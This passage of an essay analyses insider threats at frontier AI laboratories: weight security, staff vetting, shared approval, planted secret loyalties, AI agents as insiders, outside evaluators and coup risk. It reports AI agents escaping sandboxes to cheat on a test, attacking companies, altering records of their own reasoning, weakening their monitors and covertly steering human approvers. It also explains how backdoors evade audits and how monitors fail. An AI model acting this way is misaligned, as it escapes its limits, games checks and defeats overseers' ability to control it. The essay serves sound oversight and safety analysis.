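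Hardware protection is the least developed, and AI laboratories don't yet have a good equivalent of the PAL. OpenAI says it encrypts weights in storage and in transit between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. "Confidential computing" would keep the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip, where even the computer's operator couldn't read them. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips aren't good enough. The protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. Among work that still needs doing, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

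At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group separate from the product teams recommends whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that the company end its leaders' power to override that group. The group is like a bank's risk department that can object to a trade but can't stop it if the chief executive wants it. OpenAI also presents important changes to its safety framework to a safety committee of its parent foundation's board. This is a check on the executives, but the committee sees the rules rather than each decision.

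Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in writing about its own leaders. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now says its security must protect against insiders, and it recommends that the whole industry guard against them, including chief executives, at RAND's SL4. That recommendation does not commit Anthropic to guarding against its own chief executive. In a risk report the same month, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated insiders" remain "out of scope for ASL-3" and that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

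### Vetting and foreign staff

OpenAI doesn't say what its screening involves. Gekker and colleagues conclude that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are insufficient, because they typically cover only criminal records and past employment. These checks don't show whether someone has debts that a spy could exploit or is in touch with a foreign intelligence service. A government security clearance covers both, along with matters such as travel and drug use.

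Gekker and colleagues mention North Koreans who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets to benefit China. Better background checks might well have exposed the false identities. It is less clear whether they would have stopped the engineer, because someone can pass a check and start stealing later, as Leonid Smirnov did after years at his Russian nuclear plant. The experts ranked government-style checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their top ten priorities.

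Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with the top two including interviews with the employee and referees. They call this the best a private company can feasibly do, but leave open whether it is enough without government involvement.

In early June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help the agencies may offer. The partnerships are voluntary, so the memorandum doesn't require laboratories to vet anyone.

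State law is one reason companies might want the government's help with screening candidates. In California, an employer that commissions an outside report on a candidate must disclose the inquiry, get written permission, and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons, who works on economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. The government could instead keep the evidence and give the laboratory only a recommendation. That would protect its sources, but neither the laboratory nor the candidate could easily challenge a mistake.

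On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the administration seemed to move in the opposite direction. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier floated a general ban on foreign employees using frontier models at American laboratories, but dropped it after companies objected.

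The case for restrictions on foreign nationals is that showing them controlled technology already counts as an export, and an unreleased model might produce such information on demand, for example during a test of whether it can help with weapons. The case against is that a ban would do nothing about an American employee or executive and would drive many researchers to competitors, including China. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, as of 2023.

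Just Security argues for checks that depend on what a person can access. Most employees would need little more than a search of official lists. People who run weapons tests would answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most scrutiny. The Pentagon similarly investigates people in "critical" positions more deeply. This approach seems much better than judging people by nationality, but it would still leave hard cases, particularly Chinese nationals, for whom some licences are almost impossible to get.

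### What the companies leave vague

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published plans of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the strictness of the standard for a young industry doesn't fully explain the low scores.

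Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who would make the final decision or who could veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which even Barings had. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a senior executive responsible for risk.

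The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company might do more or less than it writes. They also predate Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's framework of May 2026. But OpenAI still writes that it "may solicit" the views of outside experts and will use "appropriate" security measures, and it doesn't say who approves access to the weights or whether one approver can be another's boss.

Delaney and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps with regular reports to regulators. A company would report roughly how many people can query, retrain or copy each internal model, and how many can use versions with reduced safeguards. It would also report security violations and the number of employees it had flagged as possible risks. They concede that this goes beyond current practice. They also want the details kept confidential, because publishing them would help a thief. The public would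 therefore have to trust the regulator's assessment.

OpenAI says that outside firms audit its security and try to break in. It holds common certificates such as ISO 27001, which are evidence of an orderly security programme but don't show that it could stop a determined insider.

### Safeguards switched off

The clearest outside evidence about these controls comes from their failures. In July 2026, less than two months after OpenAI published its framework, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attack came from OpenAI's models, which had broken out of the sandbox where the company was testing them and were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic admitted that its models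 had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that such gaps went beyond these cases. Gioino (2026) reported on 2 October, in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that Chan said models inside the laboratories often haven't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He was talking about controls on models, and he didn't say how often companies leave them off. But a company that doesn't monitor a model's own actions may also miss an employee who is misusing the model.

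OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) survey that a model expected to reach its "Critical" danger level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company released it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the escaped model appeared to have reached that level for hacking, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). If so, OpenAI should have had those safeguards in place before continuing development. Calvin was relying on the published wording and had no inside knowledge of the model.

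In August OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were out of date. It tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of that kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September it disclosed another escape and paused training again.

Companies may also struggle to use the logs they do keep. Chan said the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", and his colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning.

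## How far locks, shared approval and screening work for AI

Locks and two-person control were designed for weapons that hardly anyone touches. They work less well for a model that thousands of agents run all day, because a laboratory can't stop to authorise each use the way a missile crew authorises a launch. AI laboratories therefore rely on logs and automated monitors.

### Stealing something that stays where it is

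The Pentagon knows how many warheads it has, so a missing one would show up in the next count. But someone who steals model weights by copying them leaves the original in place. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and checking it regularly. That would reveal tampering but not theft, because copying the weights doesn't change the fingerprint.

Encryption is the nearest thing a laboratory has to a permissive action link (PAL), and in one respect it's stronger. A PAL has to limit wrong guesses because its code is short, whereas guessing a modern encryption key would take longer than the age of the universe. A thief would instead try to steal the key, or the decrypted weights while a chip is running them. Because a laboratory's best model runs nearly all the time, its weights are nearly always decrypted.

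Theft is also hard to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own computers, such as monitoring its use, cutting off a user, updating the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that somebody else holds. The paper is about models that companies release on purpose, but the same is true of a stolen one. ICANN could revoke a stolen root key and ask the world's resolvers to trust another, but a stolen model keeps working, though newer models would overtake it in time. Locks on weights are therefore worth having against outsiders and most employees, but they do not stop someone whose job is to run the model.

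### What it would take to check everything

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

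Suppose a laboratory's agents take a million actions a day, and two people each spend a minute checking each action. The checking would take about 33,300 hours a day, or more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts. A million is probably too low, since that is only about 33 actions each for 30,000 agents.

Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not test the summaries or the human review extensively. The company could afford to have people read more. If two people each spent a minute on every flagged transcript, the work would take about 420 shifts a week, or 83 people. But transcripts can be long, and at ten minutes each the work would take more than 800 people.

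People are also slow compared with agents. In one case OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and someone began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic found that sessions of its Claude model are idle around 80 percent of the time, waiting for a human to respond, so a company that takes people out of the process can work much faster than one that doesn't.

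### A few acts worth stopping for

Two people don't have to approve everything, though. ICANN gathers its key holders only when it needs the root key, and a laboratory could likewise require shared approval only for moving weights, starting a major training run or removing a model's safeguards. If it did twenty such things a week and five people spent four hours on each, the work would take ten full-time staff. (These figures are invented, but they could be several times too low and still be affordable.)

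AI companies already use some of these controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats approval by several people for the most sensitive assets as typical of a frontier laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model or weaken the oversight of agents. It is less clear which of these decisions companies will commit to reserving for people. Anthropic has said it is considering such a commitment but hasn't said which decisions it would cover.

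How much protection this gives depends on whether a misuse has to pass through one of the approved acts:

| Misuse | Would shared approval stop it? | What could get past |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights out of the building | Yes, if no machine releases them without approval | A thief who finds a route that the rule doesn't cover |
| Using a version without safeguards | Only if each use needs approval | Laboratories already keep such versions for testing, so nobody has to remove anything |
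| Planting a hidden loyalty in a major training run | Partly | Approvers see a plan and a budget, not every document in the training data |
| Planting one in a small adjustment afterwards | Rarely | Staff make such adjustments all the time |
| Using an approved model for a private political project | No | Each step may be permitted |

The case in the second row has already occurred. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic kept "helpful-only" snapshots of its Mythos Preview model alongside the standard one during training. Forethought draws attention to the small adjustments in the fourth row, known as fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune models as part of ordinary work, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its developer's rules. A laboratory could lower its threshold to catch these adjustments too, but the acts it caught would then no longer be rare.

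Approvers also need to know what they are approving. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people working with an AI agent chose the option it had been covertly assigned to favour 86 percent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have chosen the option anyway, but it suggests that an agent could mislead approvers who read only what it has written for them. Requiring more approvers adds little protection if they all rely on the same misleading summary.

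A laboratory could test its approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many they reject. American airport security does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. People who suspect a test pay more attention, so the results would overstate how well the approvers usually perform, but a bad score would still be informative.

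Software should also enforce the shared approval, just as the switches in a launch capsule are placed too far apart for one person to turn them together, because people in a hurry skip a rule that exists only on paper. Claude now writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. A laboratory that relies on AI to this extent would have to keep its agents from editing the software that enforces the rule.

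### Harm made of permitted steps

Someone who steals a warhead has to do at least one thing that no honest colleague would do. But Jérôme Kerviel's job at Société Générale included buying index futures, and his purchases were dangerous because of their total size.

The last row of the table is closer to Kerviel's case. Suppose an executive has agents look for weaknesses in the software that a ministry uses, draft letters to its officials, and research the law on emergency powers. Security firms, lobbyists and law students do these things every day. Forethought points out that defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it, so looking for weaknesses looks the same whether the purpose is good or bad. Because some misuse would become visible only across many sessions, Forethought wants laboratories to review patterns of use over time, along with each user's role.

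Reviewing a user's tasks together would be like the work of a bank's middle office. It would also need records that the user can't alter and reviewers with the standing to reject a powerful person's explanation. It would be harder than the bank's work because nobody has a unit, comparable to euros, for measuring how far a collection of tasks has gone towards seizing power.

Computing power may be the best substitute for cash as something to track. A large hidden project would use a lot of it, and data centres record how much each job uses, whatever the user says the job is for. Staff could compare that record with the list of approved projects, much as Barings should have compared the money it sent to Singapore with its customers' loans. Staff would still miss a project that used little computing power or was hidden inside an approved one.

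Checking afterwards is reasonable for misuse that builds up over months, provided somebody acts on what the checks find. It doesn't help once someone has copied the model weights outside the laboratory's systems, so the laboratory needs to require approval before anyone can do that.

### Loyalties planted during training

Controls on use can't stop a secret loyalty, because it is trained into the model before those controls apply. Suppose an engineer trains a model to act covertly in his interest. Two honest people could later approve its release and an authorised user could log in, all following the rules, and the model would still act for the engineer. In the same way, a perfect lock on a missile would not correct a guidance system that somebody had altered at the factory. Even a fingerprint taken at the end of training would only confirm that the altered model had not changed since.

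Security tools can flag a changed line of code, but a model learns its behaviour from data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished system. They cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. IFP, an American think tank, warns that tampering at any point in a model's creation can be difficult or impossible to detect.

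Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small open models a loyalty to one politician that appeared only in narrow circumstances, then tested whether auditors could detect it by questioning the models from outside. Five techniques failed every time unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Even with that knowledge, the highest success rate was 17 percent. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it became less precise as the share fell.

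These were small models with a narrow loyalty, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model. They are still discouraging, because most outside evaluators have only this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that these evaluators can question a model but can't examine its weights or internal workings.

An inspector would have to find that the model treats one person or organisation differently from comparable ones, and could test for this by posing the same dilemma many times, changing only whose interests were at stake. When Lamerton and Roger did this with full knowledge of the loyalty, one of their models favoured the politician it was loyal to in 18 percent of trials and each of four substitutes in 4 to 8 percent.

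The inspector needs a list of names to try, but it can be fairly short because few people could tamper with a frontier model. It would make sense to start with the laboratory's own executives and the governments most interested in its work. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes having a specific beneficiary to look for as an advantage for the defence, since other kinds of misbehaviour have none.

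The same test might also catch favouritism that nobody planned. In July 2025 the Grok 4 model turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. His company, xAI, said this was unintended.

A more capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, "Hacker-Opus", and standard alignment tests did not distinguish it from the company's production models. Examining a model's internals may help, but any model contains a great deal of information about famous people, which researchers may struggle to distinguish from loyalty to them. Reading the training data is not always enough either, because data that look harmless can pass a trait to a model.

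Inspectors therefore need to see how the model was developed as well as the model itself. Forethought proposes giving them the training code and the record of who changed it, and again segregating duties by having different teams control different stages of development. This looks more promising than questioning the finished model because it gives inspectors a chance to catch the person who tampered with it, but it fails if that person can edit the record.

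### Agents as insiders

The AI agents that write a laboratory's code have authorised access, so they are insiders too. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) ask what personnel security can teach organisations about such agents. Martin used to run the British government's agency for protective security. The paper divides the usual measures into those an organisation takes before it trusts someone and those it takes afterwards.

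Before trusting a model, a laboratory can look at where it came from, what data it learned from and how it behaves in tests, though it can't check for debts or a criminal record as it would with a person. Models are easier to test than people because they don't tire and a laboratory can run thousands of tests automatically. It can also stage a fake opportunity for sabotage and see what the model does, whereas nobody would test a soldier's reliability with a real warhead.

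The laboratory has to keep watching agents after screening them. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders became threats after they joined. An agent can also change, for instance if new data alter its behaviour or an outsider slips it malicious instructions. Agents may accumulate access as employees do, by keeping permissions from old tasks or persuading a manager that they need more. Permissions that expire with each task would limit this.

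American government programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI models. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) recommend that agencies test models under hostile conditions, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. Their advice is for government, but a laboratory could use it too. The advice depends on the monitoring staying on, but OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

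Screening a large workforce produces mostly false alarms. If 30,000 agents all run on copies of one model, however, the laboratory needs to assess only that model and can spend weeks on it. If the laboratory misses a hidden flaw, it gives insider access to 30,000 agents that all have that flaw.

Copies of an AI model are also poor checks on each other. As with two launch officers, a second reviewer adds much only if it tends to fail on different occasions from the first. Copies with exactly the same weakness fail on the same occasions, however many there are. Having one copy review another's work can still catch random mistakes, but it is close to useless against a loyalty they share.

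Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check one another. That is better, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models will probably share some blind spots. A laboratory would also have to show its most valuable code to a competitor's model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker who can reach the training pipeline might also tamper with the monitor, which is a reason to get the monitor from somewhere the attacker can't reach.

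Personnel security also relies on fear of dismissal or prison, and it isn't clear what would deter an AI agent. Martin and Mercer propose deterring the people who might plant or manipulate one.

### When only a few senior people have access

The people who could do the most damage at a laboratory are few and senior. The LessWrong forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training infrastructure and can use models without safeguards.

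With ten such people, false alarms are no longer a serious problem, and investigators could spend weeks on each. They might find debts, an addiction or foreign contacts that a spy could exploit, which is a good reason to screen senior staff. They are much less likely to find an ambition that the person has never acted on. The temptation may also come years after the check, once the model is powerful enough to be worth misusing.

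Monitoring by colleagues also gets weaker towards the top. A chief executive has few peers inside the company, and the people who see him every day depend on him for their jobs. The Pentagon's reliability programme does not cover the president, and a company's screeners would also find it awkward to certify the person who employs them.

Reducing what senior people can do alone would probably be more useful. A chief executive can run a company without being able to copy the weights or edit the training code. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" control of the training pipeline, with no exception for executives. Under such a system, rank doesn't give anyone access, and each request has to be justified separately. An executive who wanted to tamper with a model would then need help from others, any of whom might report him. But whoever administers the system must be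 able to refuse a request from a boss who can fire him.

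## How far independence and outside command work for AI

An administrator who has to refuse the chief executive needs some protection from being fired, as Lisa Cook did at the Federal Reserve. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed giving a laboratory's safety staff that kind of protection.

### Safety staff the boss can't dismiss

Caputo's main example was OpenAI in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leaders. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. They rotated every year, and no rule protected them from dismissal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it learned about dangers from people he had appointed.

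Caputo wanted the board to ratify these appointments. He also wanted rules against removing the staff and a separate fund to pay them whether or not the company grew. The Fed similarly pays its expenses with interest from the securities it owns, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money. Caputo conceded that his proposals would slow the company down and that laboratories would still need outside regulation.

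| What a central bank has | Could a law give it to a laboratory's safety staff? |
|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal | Yes |
| Its own income | Yes, for example through a levy on the company |
| A narrow instrument | Partly: the staff could have a veto over releases and large training runs, and no other power |
| A measurable target | Not yet, because nobody has agreed how to measure the danger |
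| No owners who profit from a bad decision | Not while the company has investors |

A company could adopt the first three on its own, but it could also repeal them, so a statute would be stronger. *Trump v. Slaughter* shouldn't prevent one, because that ruling concerns officials who use the president's executive power, and a laboratory's employees don't. Congress may therefore find it easier to protect a safety officer from her chief executive than to protect a regulator from the president.

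Investors are a harder problem. Commercial banks own shares in the Fed's regional banks, but the law caps their dividends and bars them from selling the shares. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which belonged to a non-profit, used its clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. Almost half of the company's safety researchers had left by the time Caputo wrote. The board had the legal power that he wants for safety staff, but it couldn't run the company without the people who preferred Altman.

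### Looking for an inflation rate

Safety staff with a veto would need a goal that outsiders could check. Otherwise nobody could tell whether they were too strict or had stopped doing their job.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

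Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found the same gap in a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The proposal makes evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability depend on "severe risk" but doesn't define the term. A government body would later work out how to measure loss of control, together with the companies it would be measuring.

The closest thing to an inflation rate may be the speed at which a company's models improve. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated this for Anthropic using the company's own index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With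 a range that wide, people could dispute whether a rule that took effect when the pace doubled should apply.

The speed of improvement also doesn't measure who controls the models. A laboratory could improve its models slowly and still give one of them a secret loyalty. A regulator could instead measure procedures, such as how many people can use a model without safeguards, but UBS also had many procedures and they did not protect it.

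### Who the custodian answers to

Theories of civilian control assume that soldiers serve a legitimate government and accept its authority. A laboratory's executives instead answer to its owners, who mostly want a return on their money, and nearly everyone a misused model could hurt owns no shares.

Anthropic has tried to deal with this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and gain more power over it over time. That weakens the profit motive. But the public doesn't choose the trustees and can't remove them, so the trustees themselves answer to no one.

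An elected government is the obvious alternative. OpenAI accepts in its proposal that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong also supports letting an elected government decide, because researchers may know best how dangerous a model is, but not how much danger the public should accept.

But the government itself may misuse the model. Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and laboratory leaders among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. A president who could direct a laboratory as he directs the Air Force would control both the armed forces and the AI systems that might replace soldiers.

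Governments could instead get only a veto. Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Under OpenAI's proposal, made eight days earlier, government evaluators would test a model before release but couldn't block the release, and the company could go ahead if they missed a deadline. A veto is safer to give a government than the power to direct a company, since nobody can seize a country just by preventing a company from selling something. But a veto over releases would do little about a model that the company keeps for its own use, and an official can still abuse it.

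### The order of June 2026

The US government already has something like a veto through its power over exports. On 12 June, a Commerce Department export order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Two weeks later the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), and four days after that it lifted the controls entirely.

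One reading is that civilian control worked. Officials worried about what a powerful model could do in foreign hands, so they halted its export. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that they lifted the controls after reviewing those concerns. The company obeyed at once, and the episode lasted 18 days.

The other reading is that the government used national security to bully a company. Zafar (2026) points out in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained its order, which followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An administration that can shut down a company's best products without giving a reason can punish a company it dislikes and frighten others into doing what it wants.

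The public can't tell which reading is right, because officials didn't publish their reasons. That is a good argument for requiring them to explain themselves, at least to a court. The day before the controls ended, the Supreme Court held that President Trump owed Lisa Cook notice and a chance to answer before he could remove her.

On either reading, the order did not protect against Anthropic's leaders. It covered foreigners, so the company's American executives could presumably keep using the models while their customers could not. For more than two weeks it left fewer people with access, which is the situation Forethought worries about.

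### METR at Anthropic

Outsiders who can't command a laboratory might still watch it from inside. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Six METR staff got equipment, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

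Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some of the evidence about risk because it would help malicious people or has commercial value. Independent evaluators can see this evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey. The October review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) took place under older terms. The reviewers read only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, although the reviewers called its report "far from adequate for confidently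 ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous.

METR had much better access for its November study. Its staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could no longer veto publication but could still redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between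 safety and making models more capable.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed once. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Both statements could be true, but only the private one would have worried readers. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

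METR accepts no payment from Anthropic but gets free use of the models. It acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the November team had turned down a job at Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have friends at the companies and share a building with some of their employees. More importantly, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

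METR is less independent than a bank supervisor because an AI laboratory can end METR's review or choose which documents it may quote, and a bank has neither power over its supervisor. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference, since bank supervisors also keep most of what they find secret. METR is more like Société Générale's back office, which had to rely on Kerviel to explain his own trades.

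Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The result was embarrassing, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei had been urging the industry to slow down while his own company sped up. Redactions also aren't always this heavy. Those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, hardly affected the conclusions except where METR said otherwise.

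Khan suggests that a laboratory file its complete report confidentially with a regulator, and that someone other than the laboratory settle disputes about redactions. This would keep secrets from competitors without letting the laboratory choose what its overseer can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full version of the November study, which wouldn't require a new law.

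### Rival laboratories

Laboratories might also restrain one another, as rival armed forces do. De Bruin found that such forces stop coups mainly by resisting them, which they do because they expect a new ruler to disband them. Competing laboratories have a similar motive, since a rival who took over the country would be unlikely to leave them in business. The laboratories could help a government find and fix the software flaws that a plotter meant to use. Forethought thinks the danger of a takeover is much greater if one project is far ahead, and advises governments not to merge the laboratories unless that is necessary to reduce another risk.

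Relying on this has two problems. Laboratories see little of each other's unreleased models, so they may not notice a plot until it is under way. They also have to stay roughly level for this to work. If the leader starts improving twice as fast while a rival six months behind keeps to the old pace, after a year the rival will be 18 months behind, measured at the old pace.

More laboratories also mean more executives who might try something. Suppose that the leaders of each laboratory have a 1 percent chance of attempting a seizure in a given year. If there is only one laboratory, half of the attempts succeed, so the risk is 0.5 percent. With four, rivals defeat nine attempts in ten, and the risk is about 4 × 1% × 10%, or 0.4 percent. Now suppose that racing one another makes all four careless about their internal controls, and the chance of an attempt doubles to 2 percent each. The risk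 becomes 0.8 percent, which is worse than with a single laboratory. (These figures are invented, and they leave out accidents, which racing would also make more likely.)

Competition also makes oversight harder, since it was Anthropic's reason for withholding METR's evidence. If all the laboratories slowed down together, as Amodei proposed, they could still compete without rushing. But each would want proof that the others had slowed, and that proof would currently come from evaluators who depend on the companies for access.

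### When nobody has to go along

Prigozhin's march on Moscow failed after no senior official joined him. In Seoul, soldiers who disliked their orders carried them out slowly enough for parliament to vote to lift martial law. Forethought's most important claim is that advanced AI would make the cooperation of such officials and soldiers unnecessary. AI would also help a ruler stay in power, because strikes don't work against a government that can replace the strikers.

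Suppose a plot needs six of ten army commanders, and each has a 30 percent chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that at least six join is about 5 percent. Now suppose copies of one AI model run all ten units, with a 30 percent chance that the model's training lets it obey the plotter. If one copy obeys, they all do, so the plot has a 30 percent chance of getting the units it needs. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. If there are three suppliers, each model has an independent 30 percent chance of obeying, and the plotter needs two of them, the chance is still about 22 percent.

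This exaggerates the difference, because real commanders watch each other and tend to move together, as Singh found in Ghana. But persuading them takes time and risks exposure, and a plotter who controls a model avoids both. Identical copies can also help the defence. A model that reliably refuses to take part in a coup will refuse in every unit at once, without waiting to see who is winning.

AI guards would change the guardianship dilemma. The Praetorians were dangerous to emperors because they wanted money and could get it by replacing the emperor. An AI guard that wanted nothing for itself would remove that danger for the ruler, but it would leave everyone else with a ruler whom nobody could disobey. The guard might also have aims of its own. Forethought considers it possible that someone could seize power with an AI that only appears loyal and then lose that power to it.

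A plotter's human allies also have a reason to hesitate, because once he is in power and has enough loyal machines, he can do without them. But they would have to refuse early, while he still needs them.

OpenAI's employees decided the company's 2023 leadership dispute by threatening to leave. If AI agents did most of a laboratory's work, a threat to resign would matter much less, and the winner of such a dispute might be whoever the agents obeyed.

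### Can the old institutions be adapted?

Caputo and Amodei both assume that familiar institutions can be adjusted to fit AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that this would work for an AI that understood far more than the people overseeing it. A legislature can safely delegate power to a central bank because it can follow what the bank does, judge the results and take the power back. The overseers of such an AI might not be able to do any of these things. Checks that normally back each other up would then fail together, because courts, auditors and legislators all need to understand what they are checking. Rost thinks better institutions could solve some of these problems, but that others need new political theory.

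That argument is about a superintelligent system with authority to govern, which no laboratory has. It is also less convincing about taking power back than about judging results. Inspectors can switch off a data centre without understanding a model's reasoning, provided that they control the switch and the model hasn't been copied elsewhere. But they must also know when to switch it off, and Rost's objection is serious on that point.

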